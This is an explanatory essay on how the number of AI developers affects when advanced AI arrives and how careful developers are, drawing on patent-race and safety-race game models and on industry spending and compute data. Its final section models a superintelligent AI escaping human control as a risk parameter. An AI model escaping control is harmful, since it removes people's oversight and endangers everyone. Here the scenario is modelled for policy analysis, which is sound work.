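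The assumption that small developers search as well as large ones matters even more. If a developer's hazard rate is instead proportional to its compute, splitting the chips leaves the industry's total rate at 0.1, and extra developers never make AI arrive sooner. Expected arrival moves from 10.4 years with one developer to 10.7 with four and 11.1 with sixteen. If each developer brings its own full supply of compute, extra developers never delay arrival. The threshold stays at year 3, and with four developers AI arrives after 3.8 years on average.

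The previous section's evidence about compute and ideas is mixed. The transformer's inventors needed no more than 64 chips for any experiment, which supports a hazard rate that depends little on compute. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments in 2024 suggests the rate depends on compute quite a lot, at least for the kind of research large companies do now.

### How rivals change each developer's effort

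The formulas so far hold each developer's effort fixed, but a company may spend more or less when it faces more rivals. Economists first studied this with models of patent races. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, $n$ identical firms each make a single payment $x$ at the start. This gives each firm a hazard rate $h(x)$ of completing an invention, with diminishing returns once $x$ is large enough. The first firm to finish takes the whole reward.

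Each firm chooses its payment to maximise its expected profit:

$$\frac{V h(x)}{r\,(a + r + h(x))} - x$$

Here $V$ is the yearly reward for winning, $r$ is the interest rate and $a$ is the sum of the rivals' hazard rates. Loury looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Adding rivals raises $a$, which makes each firm less likely to collect the reward but doesn't reduce what it has to pay, so each firm spends less. The expected date, $1/(n h(x))$, still comes earlier, provided firms respond only mildly to changes in each other's spending.

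Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay and got the opposite result for effort. Each firm in their model pays a fixed cost $F$ at the start and then keeps paying at a rate $x$ until someone succeeds. If $V$ now stands for the full value of winning, expected profit is

$$\frac{V h(x) - x}{a + h(x) + r} - F$$

Extra rivals still make a firm less likely to win, but they also end the race sooner, so the firm expects to pay for less time. The reason it spends more is easier to see if we rearrange the condition for its best choice:

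$$(V - \pi)\, h'(x) = 1$$

Here $\pi$ is the value of staying in the race, before subtracting the fixed cost, and $h'(x)$ is the increase in the hazard rate per unit of extra spending. A firm that wins gains $V$ but gives up $\pi$, because the race is over. With more rivals, $\pi$ is smaller, so the firm gains more by winning and spends more. The expected arrival date comes earlier both because there are more firms and because each spends more.

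For example, suppose that firms are very patient, that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate, and that the number of firms rises from two to five. If each firm's effort stayed the same, the expected wait would fall by 60%. In Loury's model, each firm spends 36% less and the wait falls by 50%. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends at a 78% higher rate and the wait falls by 70%.

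AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre that a company commits to years in advance resembles Loury's single payment, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. Neither model accounts for the other uses a company can still make of its data centre after losing the race.

Factors other than the timing of payments also affect effort. In *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019), firms invest continuously while competing in an ordinary market. Each firm does less research as the number of firms rises, as in Loury's model, but the industry does more in total. The prediction that rivals raise total effort therefore looks more robust than any prediction about a single firm's effort.

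The change in effort can be large. Gan's model, in which labs also weigh the risk of catastrophe, gives a takeoff period of 27.7 months for two labs and 14.6 months for four. The extra labs take no compute from the others, and the whole difference comes from each lab putting a larger share of its compute into research. These numbers depend heavily on how much the labs gain from arriving early. Gan set that gain so that three labs would race at a speed he had assumed.

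Competition may also attract more effort than the speed-up is worth. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that this can happen because a firm counts the whole prize as its gain from winning, while society gains only from getting the result sooner than the firm's rivals would have delivered it. In the earlier example with a hazard rate of 0.1, a fifth developer shortens the average search from two and a half years to two. But its owners have a one-in-five chance of winning the entire prize, which may justify far more spending than a six-month speed-up would.

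### What a head start changes

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg and colleagues, 1983) points out that they are hardly races at all, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Memoryless models may fit the search for a completely unknown idea, but they fit scaling poorly, because past investment in scaling clearly brings a firm closer to success.

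*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys models in which a firm succeeds once its total research passes a threshold. In these models, firms compete hard while they are level. Once one is far enough ahead, its rivals give up because they can no longer win, and new entrants that start far behind don't affect the leader's pace. If AI development works like this, a weak tenth developer would change the arrival date only by taking chips from the leader.

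Uncertainty makes it harder for a leader to discourage its rivals. Doraszelski studied a race in which past research raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. In his simulations, the leader can cut its spending and rely on the knowledge it has built up, and a firm that is behind sometimes spends more than the leader. Adding a developer could therefore speed up the companies that are behind while the leader slows down, so the first arrival could come earlier or later.

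### What changes when developers learn from each other

A spillover is a benefit that one developer's research gives to others through publication, copying or staff who move between developers. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) explains that the basic patent-race models have no spillovers, and that the first inventor gets the entire reward while everyone else gets nothing.

On the scaling route, spillovers shorten the delay caused by dividing the industry. In the previous section's estimates, effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year, including a factor of three from better algorithms. If every developer benefits from every improvement, effective compute doubles in about 3.2 months, and a split among four developers delays arrival by a little over six months instead of a year.

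Secrecy can greatly lengthen the delay caused by splitting development. Suppose four developers who share nothing each achieve only a twofold efficiency gain a year, while a merged project still achieves threefold. In the previous section's example, where the wait was 2.7 years, the four developers would take 3.8 years. The twofold figure is invented, but the example shows that a small difference in yearly progress can more than double the delay. Even if the developers shared all their algorithms, their chips would still be divided among them.

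On the breakthrough route, the effect of spillovers depends on what developers share and when. If they share partial results and failed experiments, each can avoid repeating the others' work, which raises its chance of a breakthrough in any given year. But sharing may also lead them all to the approach that looks most promising, leaving fewer independent searches. Early sharing could therefore slow discovery if that approach turns out to be a dead end.

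Once someone has found the idea, a leak can make advanced AI arrive sooner by letting a company with more compute use it. The combined example doesn't show this effect because all its developers are the same size. Suppose a company with a sixteenth of the industry's compute finds the idea early, while the largest company has half. The small company would cross the threshold in year 5, but the largest could cross it in year 3.5 if it learned the idea in time. New funding for the small company could have a similar effect, as Nvidia's investment in SSI was meant to.

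Spillovers also change how much developers want to spend. Gilbert finds that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights and weakens it when rivals can use the invention too, with important exceptions to both. Easy copying might therefore make each experiment more useful to the industry but reduce the number of experiments companies pay for. It could also change the number of companies. *R&D Spillovers, Innovation, and Entry* (Khazabi and Quyen, 2012) finds that the strength of spillovers affects how many firms enter and how much research they do.

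Companies can partly control which discoveries reach their competitors. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that make a useful intermediate discovery and must decide whether to disclose it. In their model, firms tend to keep these discoveries secret when the reward for winning is very large, which slows the field. A larger prize makes each firm work harder in the patent-race models, but if it also stops developers from publishing, advanced AI could arrive later.

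## Has the entry of new developers sped AI up?

To apply the formulas for the arrival date, we need to know four things about the real industry: how much extra investment a newcomer causes, how it changes the division of chips, how quickly ideas pass between companies, and whether the newcomer tries anything new. There is some evidence on all four, but it comes from a single history, so we can't observe when something like ChatGPT would have appeared if OpenAI had not been founded in 2015.

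### Did rivals make each other spend more?

OpenAI's founders wanted a competitor to Google. Elon Musk, one of them, testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI back then (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with him. The non-profit eventually raised about $135 million, so the announcement greatly overstated how much new money the rivalry had brought in.

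OpenAI sought larger sums later, for both technical and competitive reasons. A second set of emails, which OpenAI (2024) released in December 2024, shows that in July 2017 Ilya Sutskever wanted to increase its stock of chips from 600 to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus running costs. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. OpenAI says that while training an AI to play the video game Dota, its researchers discovered that they needed far more compute than they had expected. They would have learned this without any rivals. But Musk also told them in December 2018 that without a dramatic change they had no chance of being relevant beside Google, and that they needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could raise such sums. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer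 argued this step was critical to staying competitive with DeepMind. OpenAI's account is not impartial, because it chose which emails to publish and was defending the decision in court.

Microsoft's emails are better evidence. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). Nadella copied in the finance chief and replied that the email explained why he wanted "to do this" (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year. Because the executives were writing privately before the deal, and the emails came out only years later in an antitrust case against Google, they are good evidence that fear of Google led Microsoft to fund OpenAI. They don't show whether Microsoft would have spent the same money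 on AI a little later anyway.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to declare a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In April it merged two of its research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into one, which Alba and Love (2023) called its latest move to keep from falling behind. Pichai wrote on Google's blog that a single team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

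Pichai later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). This is a rare example of a participant's estimate of how much a rival sped things up. But it covers only a product launch, and Pichai had an obvious reason to say that Google had not been far behind.

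Spending across the industry changed at about the same time:

- At Amazon's cloud business, capital spending as a share of revenue drifted down from 2015 to 2023 and then climbed to over 75%, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.
- Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes.
- Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and neared half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. That implies a little over $100 billion a year at the start.

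The timing is consistent with OpenAI setting off the boom. ChatGPT gave companies reasons to invest both by threatening Google's business and by showing how many people wanted a chatbot. But any company that released a good chatbot first would have shown the same demand, so the boom is stronger evidence that the first release increased investment than that rivalry did.

Spending did not visibly change after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. The largest data-centre operators spent $127 billion in the second quarter of that year, 72% more than a year earlier, and their spending over four quarters had also grown 72%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025). Companies plan data centres well in advance, so a comparison this soon could miss an effect, but no surge followed later either. Epoch AI reported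 in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Competition could still have sustained this growth if companies would otherwise have cut back.

OpenAI mostly moved existing resources around in its "code red" of December 2025. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The newsletter Artificial Ignorance also described daily calls and temporary staff transfers. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a Fortune (2025) conference that a big part of the aim was to improve the models faster.

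None of this required a larger budget, and some of it could have slowed progress. The postponed projects included autonomous agents, which are arguably closer to advanced AI than a better chatbot is. They also included major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030 (Fortune, 17 December 2025), and less revenue would eventually mean less money for chips.

### How divided is the compute?

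The delay from dividing chips depends on the largest developer's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives chip estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The last column is each developer's share of the five-company total.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
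| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

A project that merged all five would have 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months. At that rate, the merged project would be about 11 months ahead of OpenAI. If Google DeepMind was at the top of its range, the merged project would have 2.8 times as much compute as the largest developer, and its lead would fall to about nine months.

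In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) reached a similar result for the United States. They estimated that consolidating the country's AI compute would give the largest project four to five times as much and bring scaling forward by about a year. With spending at the level of the Apollo programme, about 0.8% of American GDP, the gain would be about two years. They warned that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that extra chips cannot remove all of this delay.

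Epoch's figures include the chips that serve customers, which made up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A merged project that shut down its products could use those chips for research and gain perhaps another six months, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for new chips. Its chips would also be spread across many places, though Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that this need not prevent a single large training run. It describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run across data centres near 23 existing gas power plants.

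So far, new developers have been able to get chips without taking them all from each other. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other services, such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. When a new developer outbids the companies running those services, more compute goes to advanced AI, even if chip factories don't increase production.

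This room for growth may not last. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. After that, a newcomer could get chips only from its competitors or from new production. There are already signs of scarcity. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

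Developers can also rent computing power to each other, which undoes some of the division. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or roughly half of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. A large part of the computing power that xAI built after entering in 2023 therefore now serves a stronger competitor. If such deals become common, weak entrants will cause less delay than the threshold formula implies, and may speed AI up by financing data centres that the leaders later use.

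### How quickly do advances spread?

The best available measure of how fast capability spreads is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. In October 2026, it found a longer lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Neither figure covers unreleased models.

A four-month gap is surprisingly short given how few chips Chinese developers have. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s. If one developer had a quarter of that, it would have a seventh of OpenAI's compute and, if compute doubles every six months, would be 17 months behind. The quarter is invented, but no plausible share gives a gap as short as four months. Borrowed methods are a likely explanation. Chinese developers may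 also be more efficient or rent chips abroad, and their models may perform better on benchmarks than in use.

Ideas seem to spread faster than the ability to use them. AI Singapore's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) includes an email claiming that rivals could re-implement any published algorithm "almost immediately", but that algorithms were useless without scale. Microsoft's experience supports this. Google published the language model BERT, yet Microsoft's engineers needed six months to copy it because they lacked the infrastructure, according to Moomoo's account of the 2019 emails. By contrast, Google could announce Bard within weeks of ChatGPT because it already had a suitable model, LaMDA.

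Developers expected to become more secretive as the stakes rose. In OpenAI's early days, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. Apart from a slight widening since October 2025, there is little sign in the open-weight lag that secrecy has slowed the spread of ideas since then.

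Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and keeping research unpublished does little to stop that. In January 2018 Brockman listed eight recent breakthroughs, including the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet. For four of the eight, he noted that a leading inventor had since moved to OpenAI or Google. More recently, dozens of top researchers left OpenAI for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Goldman. Such moves spread knowledge without adding researchers to the industry. When OpenAI began in 2015, Altman expected DeepMind to make OpenAI's recruits large counteroffers "to try to kill it", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

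### Do developers try different things?

The evidence on whether newcomers search independently for new ideas is mostly anecdotal. Every modern large language model uses Google's transformer, which is consistent with Sutskever's complaint about copying, but two companies can share a basic design and still do very different research.

Brockman's list suggests that ideas used to come from many places. Three of the eight breakthroughs he listed came from graduate students, two from DeepMind, and one each from Google, Facebook and Nvidia. He was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI compared well with its rivals, so he had little reason to exaggerate how much others had achieved. The list ends in early 2018, before training a leading model became so expensive.

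OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to predict what a new developer will contribute. In 2017, its leaders thought that self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other, was a key path to AGI. DeepMind was already using it in games such as Go. When Altman updated Musk in December 2018, he described plans for Dota and robot hands before language, where he hoped the company would soon have "a good dialogue bot". OpenAI became famous for research that its founders had not emphasised to their funders. Someone deciding in 2017 whether the world needed another AI developer could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was repeating DeepMind's work.

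Whether a small company can still do this depends on how much compute a search for ideas needs, and Sutskever has given different answers. In February 2016 he wrote that AI lacked key ideas and that massive clusters played "a less important role". By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that university labs had been able to compete with Google because its extra machines only let it run more experiments at once. Once researchers could link hundreds of chips for one much larger experiment, the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times bigger. His later claim that SSI has enough compute to prove a new idea is closer to his 2016 view.

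Google's merger of two groups with different research traditions doesn't show whether separate teams make faster progress. About two and a half years after the merger, Gemini 3 was strong enough to alarm OpenAI, so losing a separate team plainly did not cripple Google. But Google also spent far more on chips over those years, and nobody can know what two independent groups would have found with the same money.

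### Faster, or only more divided?

The best argument that entry sped AI up is that newcomers did what established companies had reasons to postpone. Google had invented the transformer and built LaMDA, but Pichai says its chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. OpenAI, which had a much smaller business to protect, released ChatGPT. Rivals then reorganised their research, and the industry's spending rose sharply. OpenAI was also first with reasoning training. Microsoft's emails show that competition was already drawing money into AI in 2019, before there was a popular product to copy.

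The best reply is that the investment would have come anyway. Sutskever's emails describe Google using a hundred times the usual amount of compute to design a single image classifier in 2017, so OpenAI was not the only company that saw what scale could do. If ChatGPT had not existed and Google had launched a chatbot a few months later, customers would have wanted it just as much and investors would have noticed. On this view, OpenAI and the companies that followed it mainly took researchers from Google and divided chips that one or two companies would otherwise have used.

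A rough calculation for the scaling route shows that whether newcomers sped AI up depends on how far they brought the boom forward. Today's division of compute delays advanced AI by about 11 months compared with one merged project. Compute would probably have been divided even without the newcomers, because Google and Facebook both had large AI groups before OpenAI existed. Suppose the leading company would have held half the compute. That division would have caused a six-month delay, so the newcomers added only about five months. If they brought the boom forward by three months, they delayed advanced AI by two months overall, but if they brought it forward by two years, they sped it up by 19 months.

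Pichai's "few months" is close to the break-even point, but launching a chatbot is a much smaller step than committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. A company with no serious competitor could have launched cautiously and waited to see how much money the product made before spending that much. So OpenAI's entry probably sped AI up, though by how much is very uncertain.

The case that new developers sped AI up is weaker for those that arrived after the boom began. By then the leading companies were already increasing their spending very quickly, and no later entrant has caused a comparable jump. As the leaders use more of the world's chips, another American company that trains similar models in a similar way will increasingly have to take its compute from them. A new company would be more likely to bring advanced AI closer if it had an idea the leaders lacked.

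## When does an extra competitor make every developer less careful?

A company can respond to a new rival by cutting its safety testing, and its competitors may then cut theirs. Much of the theory on this question builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, an extra team usually makes the others less careful, with an exception that depends on what the teams know about each other.

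### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

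The smaller $\mu$ is, the more a team can gain from recklessness relative to capability. If $\mu$ is 0.1, dropping all precautions helps a team ten times as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If $\mu$ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of capability.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, where $e$ is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds instead. In an example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if it admires the winner. Bova and colleagues show that firms could lower their enmity by agreeing in advance that the winner will give away part of its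 profits.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams face the same choice, so in the symmetric Nash equilibrium they choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. To find that $s$, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ either way and the team values its own success $e$ more than a rival's. The gain is $\varepsilon s e/\mu$.
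- The team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now $\varepsilon$ more likely to cause a disaster. The cost is $\varepsilon/n$.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is below $en$. If $\mu$ is higher, every team chooses complete safety.

An extra team reduces the expected harm from each team's own small cut in safety but doesn't change what that team gains from it. Each of twenty teams is unlikely to win, so its own carelessness will probably never matter. With $\mu = e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

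The risk in the formula depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a few bitter rivals can be more dangerous than many friendly ones. For example, with invented enmities of 1 for two national projects and 0.3 for five companies, the formula gives risks of 50% and 33% respectively.

### When more teams are safer

Teams behave differently if each knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one can win only by taking risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability $c$ chooses

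$$s = \frac{c}{e(n-1) + 1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety against one rival, but a capability of 3 against four rivals.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, $s$, depends only on its lead over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's, so its payoff would be less than $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, again up to a maximum of 1. An extra team affects the leader only if it ends up first or second. But the average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, so adding teams tends to shrink the lead.

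The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the average risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=4$ | 5 teams, $\mu=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

The exception is in the middle row. When teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is 4, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

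The full reason is slightly more complicated. With two teams, the winner takes some risk only if both have a capability below 1.5, which happens 14% of the time. With five, all of them must be below 3, which happens 24% of the time. The winner therefore cuts corners more often with five teams. But the best of five is usually not far below 3, so its average risk when it cuts corners is 17%, compared with 33% for the best of two. At $\mu = 6$, the winner also cuts corners less often with five teams, and the overall risk falls from 2.1% to 0.5%.

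This exception is unlikely to describe AI today. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if $\mu$ is above about 3.8, meaning that differences in capability can be nearly four times as large as the progress a team gives up by being fully safe. Developers would also have to know little about each other, whereas they can now learn a lot from public rankings. If they knew everything about each other, going from two teams to five would more than double the risk. Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real developers, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages.

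### What developers know about each other

Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if both teams know both. They thought the situation in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work. Developers now know much more about both, which in this model makes them less careful.

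It's always safest for teams to know nothing, but if they already know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can lower the risk. In the table, when $\mu$ is 1 and there are two teams, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when they learn each other's capabilities, because some teams discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this benefit is more common if luck also affects who wins. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. They replaced this rule with a probability:

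$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_1 - k_2))}$$

Here $k$ is a competitor's capability minus its safety, and $m$ is how decisive the race is. If $m$ is 6, a lead of 0.1 in $k$ wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. As $m$ grows without limit, the formula approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with two competitors and an enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if $m$ is above 6, and safer if $m$ is below 6. A lower $m$ means that luck matters more, and when luck matters a lot, even closely matched competitors gain little by cutting safety. Knowing neither capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

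They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so the danger depends partly on whether AI needs new ideas. They expect a race to be decisive when the technology builds on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers must search through a wide range of ideas. If scaling is enough, developers with similar amounts of compute would therefore have a strong reason to cut safety. If AI still needs a breakthrough, a small cut to safety would do less to help any of them win.

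The historical examples fit the model but don't test it well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its funding. It later went ahead with the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the country had also entered the Second World War in the meantime, which would have made its leaders hurry anyway.

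The Cold War missile race shows the danger of false beliefs about a rival's progress. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States rapidly built more missiles, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four to its own 40. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could frighten its rivals in the same way.

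### Why the distance to the goal matters

A developer may also be more careful if the end of the race is far away. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with $W$ rounds of development. The teams share revenue $b$ in each round, and the first team to finish the last round wins a much larger prize, $B$. Safe teams pay a cost in every round. Unsafe teams avoid this cost and work $v$ times as fast, but a team that is always unsafe has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If someone catches a team being unsafe, the team loses that round's revenue but can still win the prize.

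Teams in this model tend to copy whichever teams have done better rather than work out their best choice, so the results show which kind of behaviour spreads.

In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000 and revenue is 4 a round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the revenue, and unsafe behaviour spreads unless a setback is very likely. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round. Safe behaviour then usually spreads, because a team would lose far more revenue from a setback than it could gain by being fast.

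For short races, the authors derive two thresholds for $p$. They count payoffs per round, so a team that works 1.5 times as fast gets 1.5 times as much from the same prize. Two unsafe teams each expect $(1-p)v$ times what two safe teams would get, so both do better by being safe if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. If a team's rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the team does better by being safe only if

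$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

With $v = 1.5$, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all the teams would do better if everyone acted safely. Above 78%, the risk is high enough to keep teams acting safely.

Han and colleagues found that having more teams raises the upper threshold, the setback risk above which teams learn to be safe, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. If we extend their calculation from two teams to five, and assume that every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the threshold rises from 78% to about 94%. At a setback risk of 85%, two teams would learn to be safe but five would learn to be unsafe.

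An extra developer could therefore make others less careful in two ways. It adds another team that might be unsafe, and if it brings advanced AI closer, it also turns a long race into a short one. Developers act on the timeline they expect, so a widely believed forecast of advanced AI within two years might have the same effect even if it were wrong. However, today's leading developers already earn a lot from their models, so they have more to lose from a setback than a company whose only reward would come from winning the race.

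The model is less useful for deciding how much risk society should accept, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. Even when they let a setback spread, it spreads only to other developers, so harm to the public doesn't count. By this measure, they call unsafe development the better collective outcome when $p$ is below 33%, and in long races they sometimes recommend encouraging it.

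### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that description is right, a developer that promised to slow down would have a reason to break its promise even if it completely trusted its rivals to slow down too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is large enough. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one or both build it, the AI escapes control with probability $q$, and both sides lose $D$. If the AI stays under control, the winner gains $W$ and the other side loses $W$. A side that builds alone wins, and if both build, each has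 an even chance of winning.

Building it alone is worth $(1-q)W - qD$. This is negative if

$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

Above this threshold, a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, so each wants to take part only if the other will. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

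The main reply is that both sides may still race. In this model, if the rival is going to build the AI anyway, holding back doesn't reduce the danger and turns an even chance of winning into certain defeat. So a side that expects the other to race does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain. The essay accepts this and says the hard part is for each side to be sure what the other is doing.

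At RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that being first is worth 100 more than being second. Accelerating then gains the country 20 on average. If the harm to each country from the added danger is less than 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 20, both can safely hold back if they trust each other, but both accelerating is still an equilibrium.

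Trust is also harder to maintain in this model when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which cautious development may yield more than acceleration until AGI arrives. Suppose that a country gains 20 from accelerating, as before, and loses 10 from the added danger. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to yield only about 0.5 more per round than acceleration to keep both countries from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, caution has to yield 10 more.

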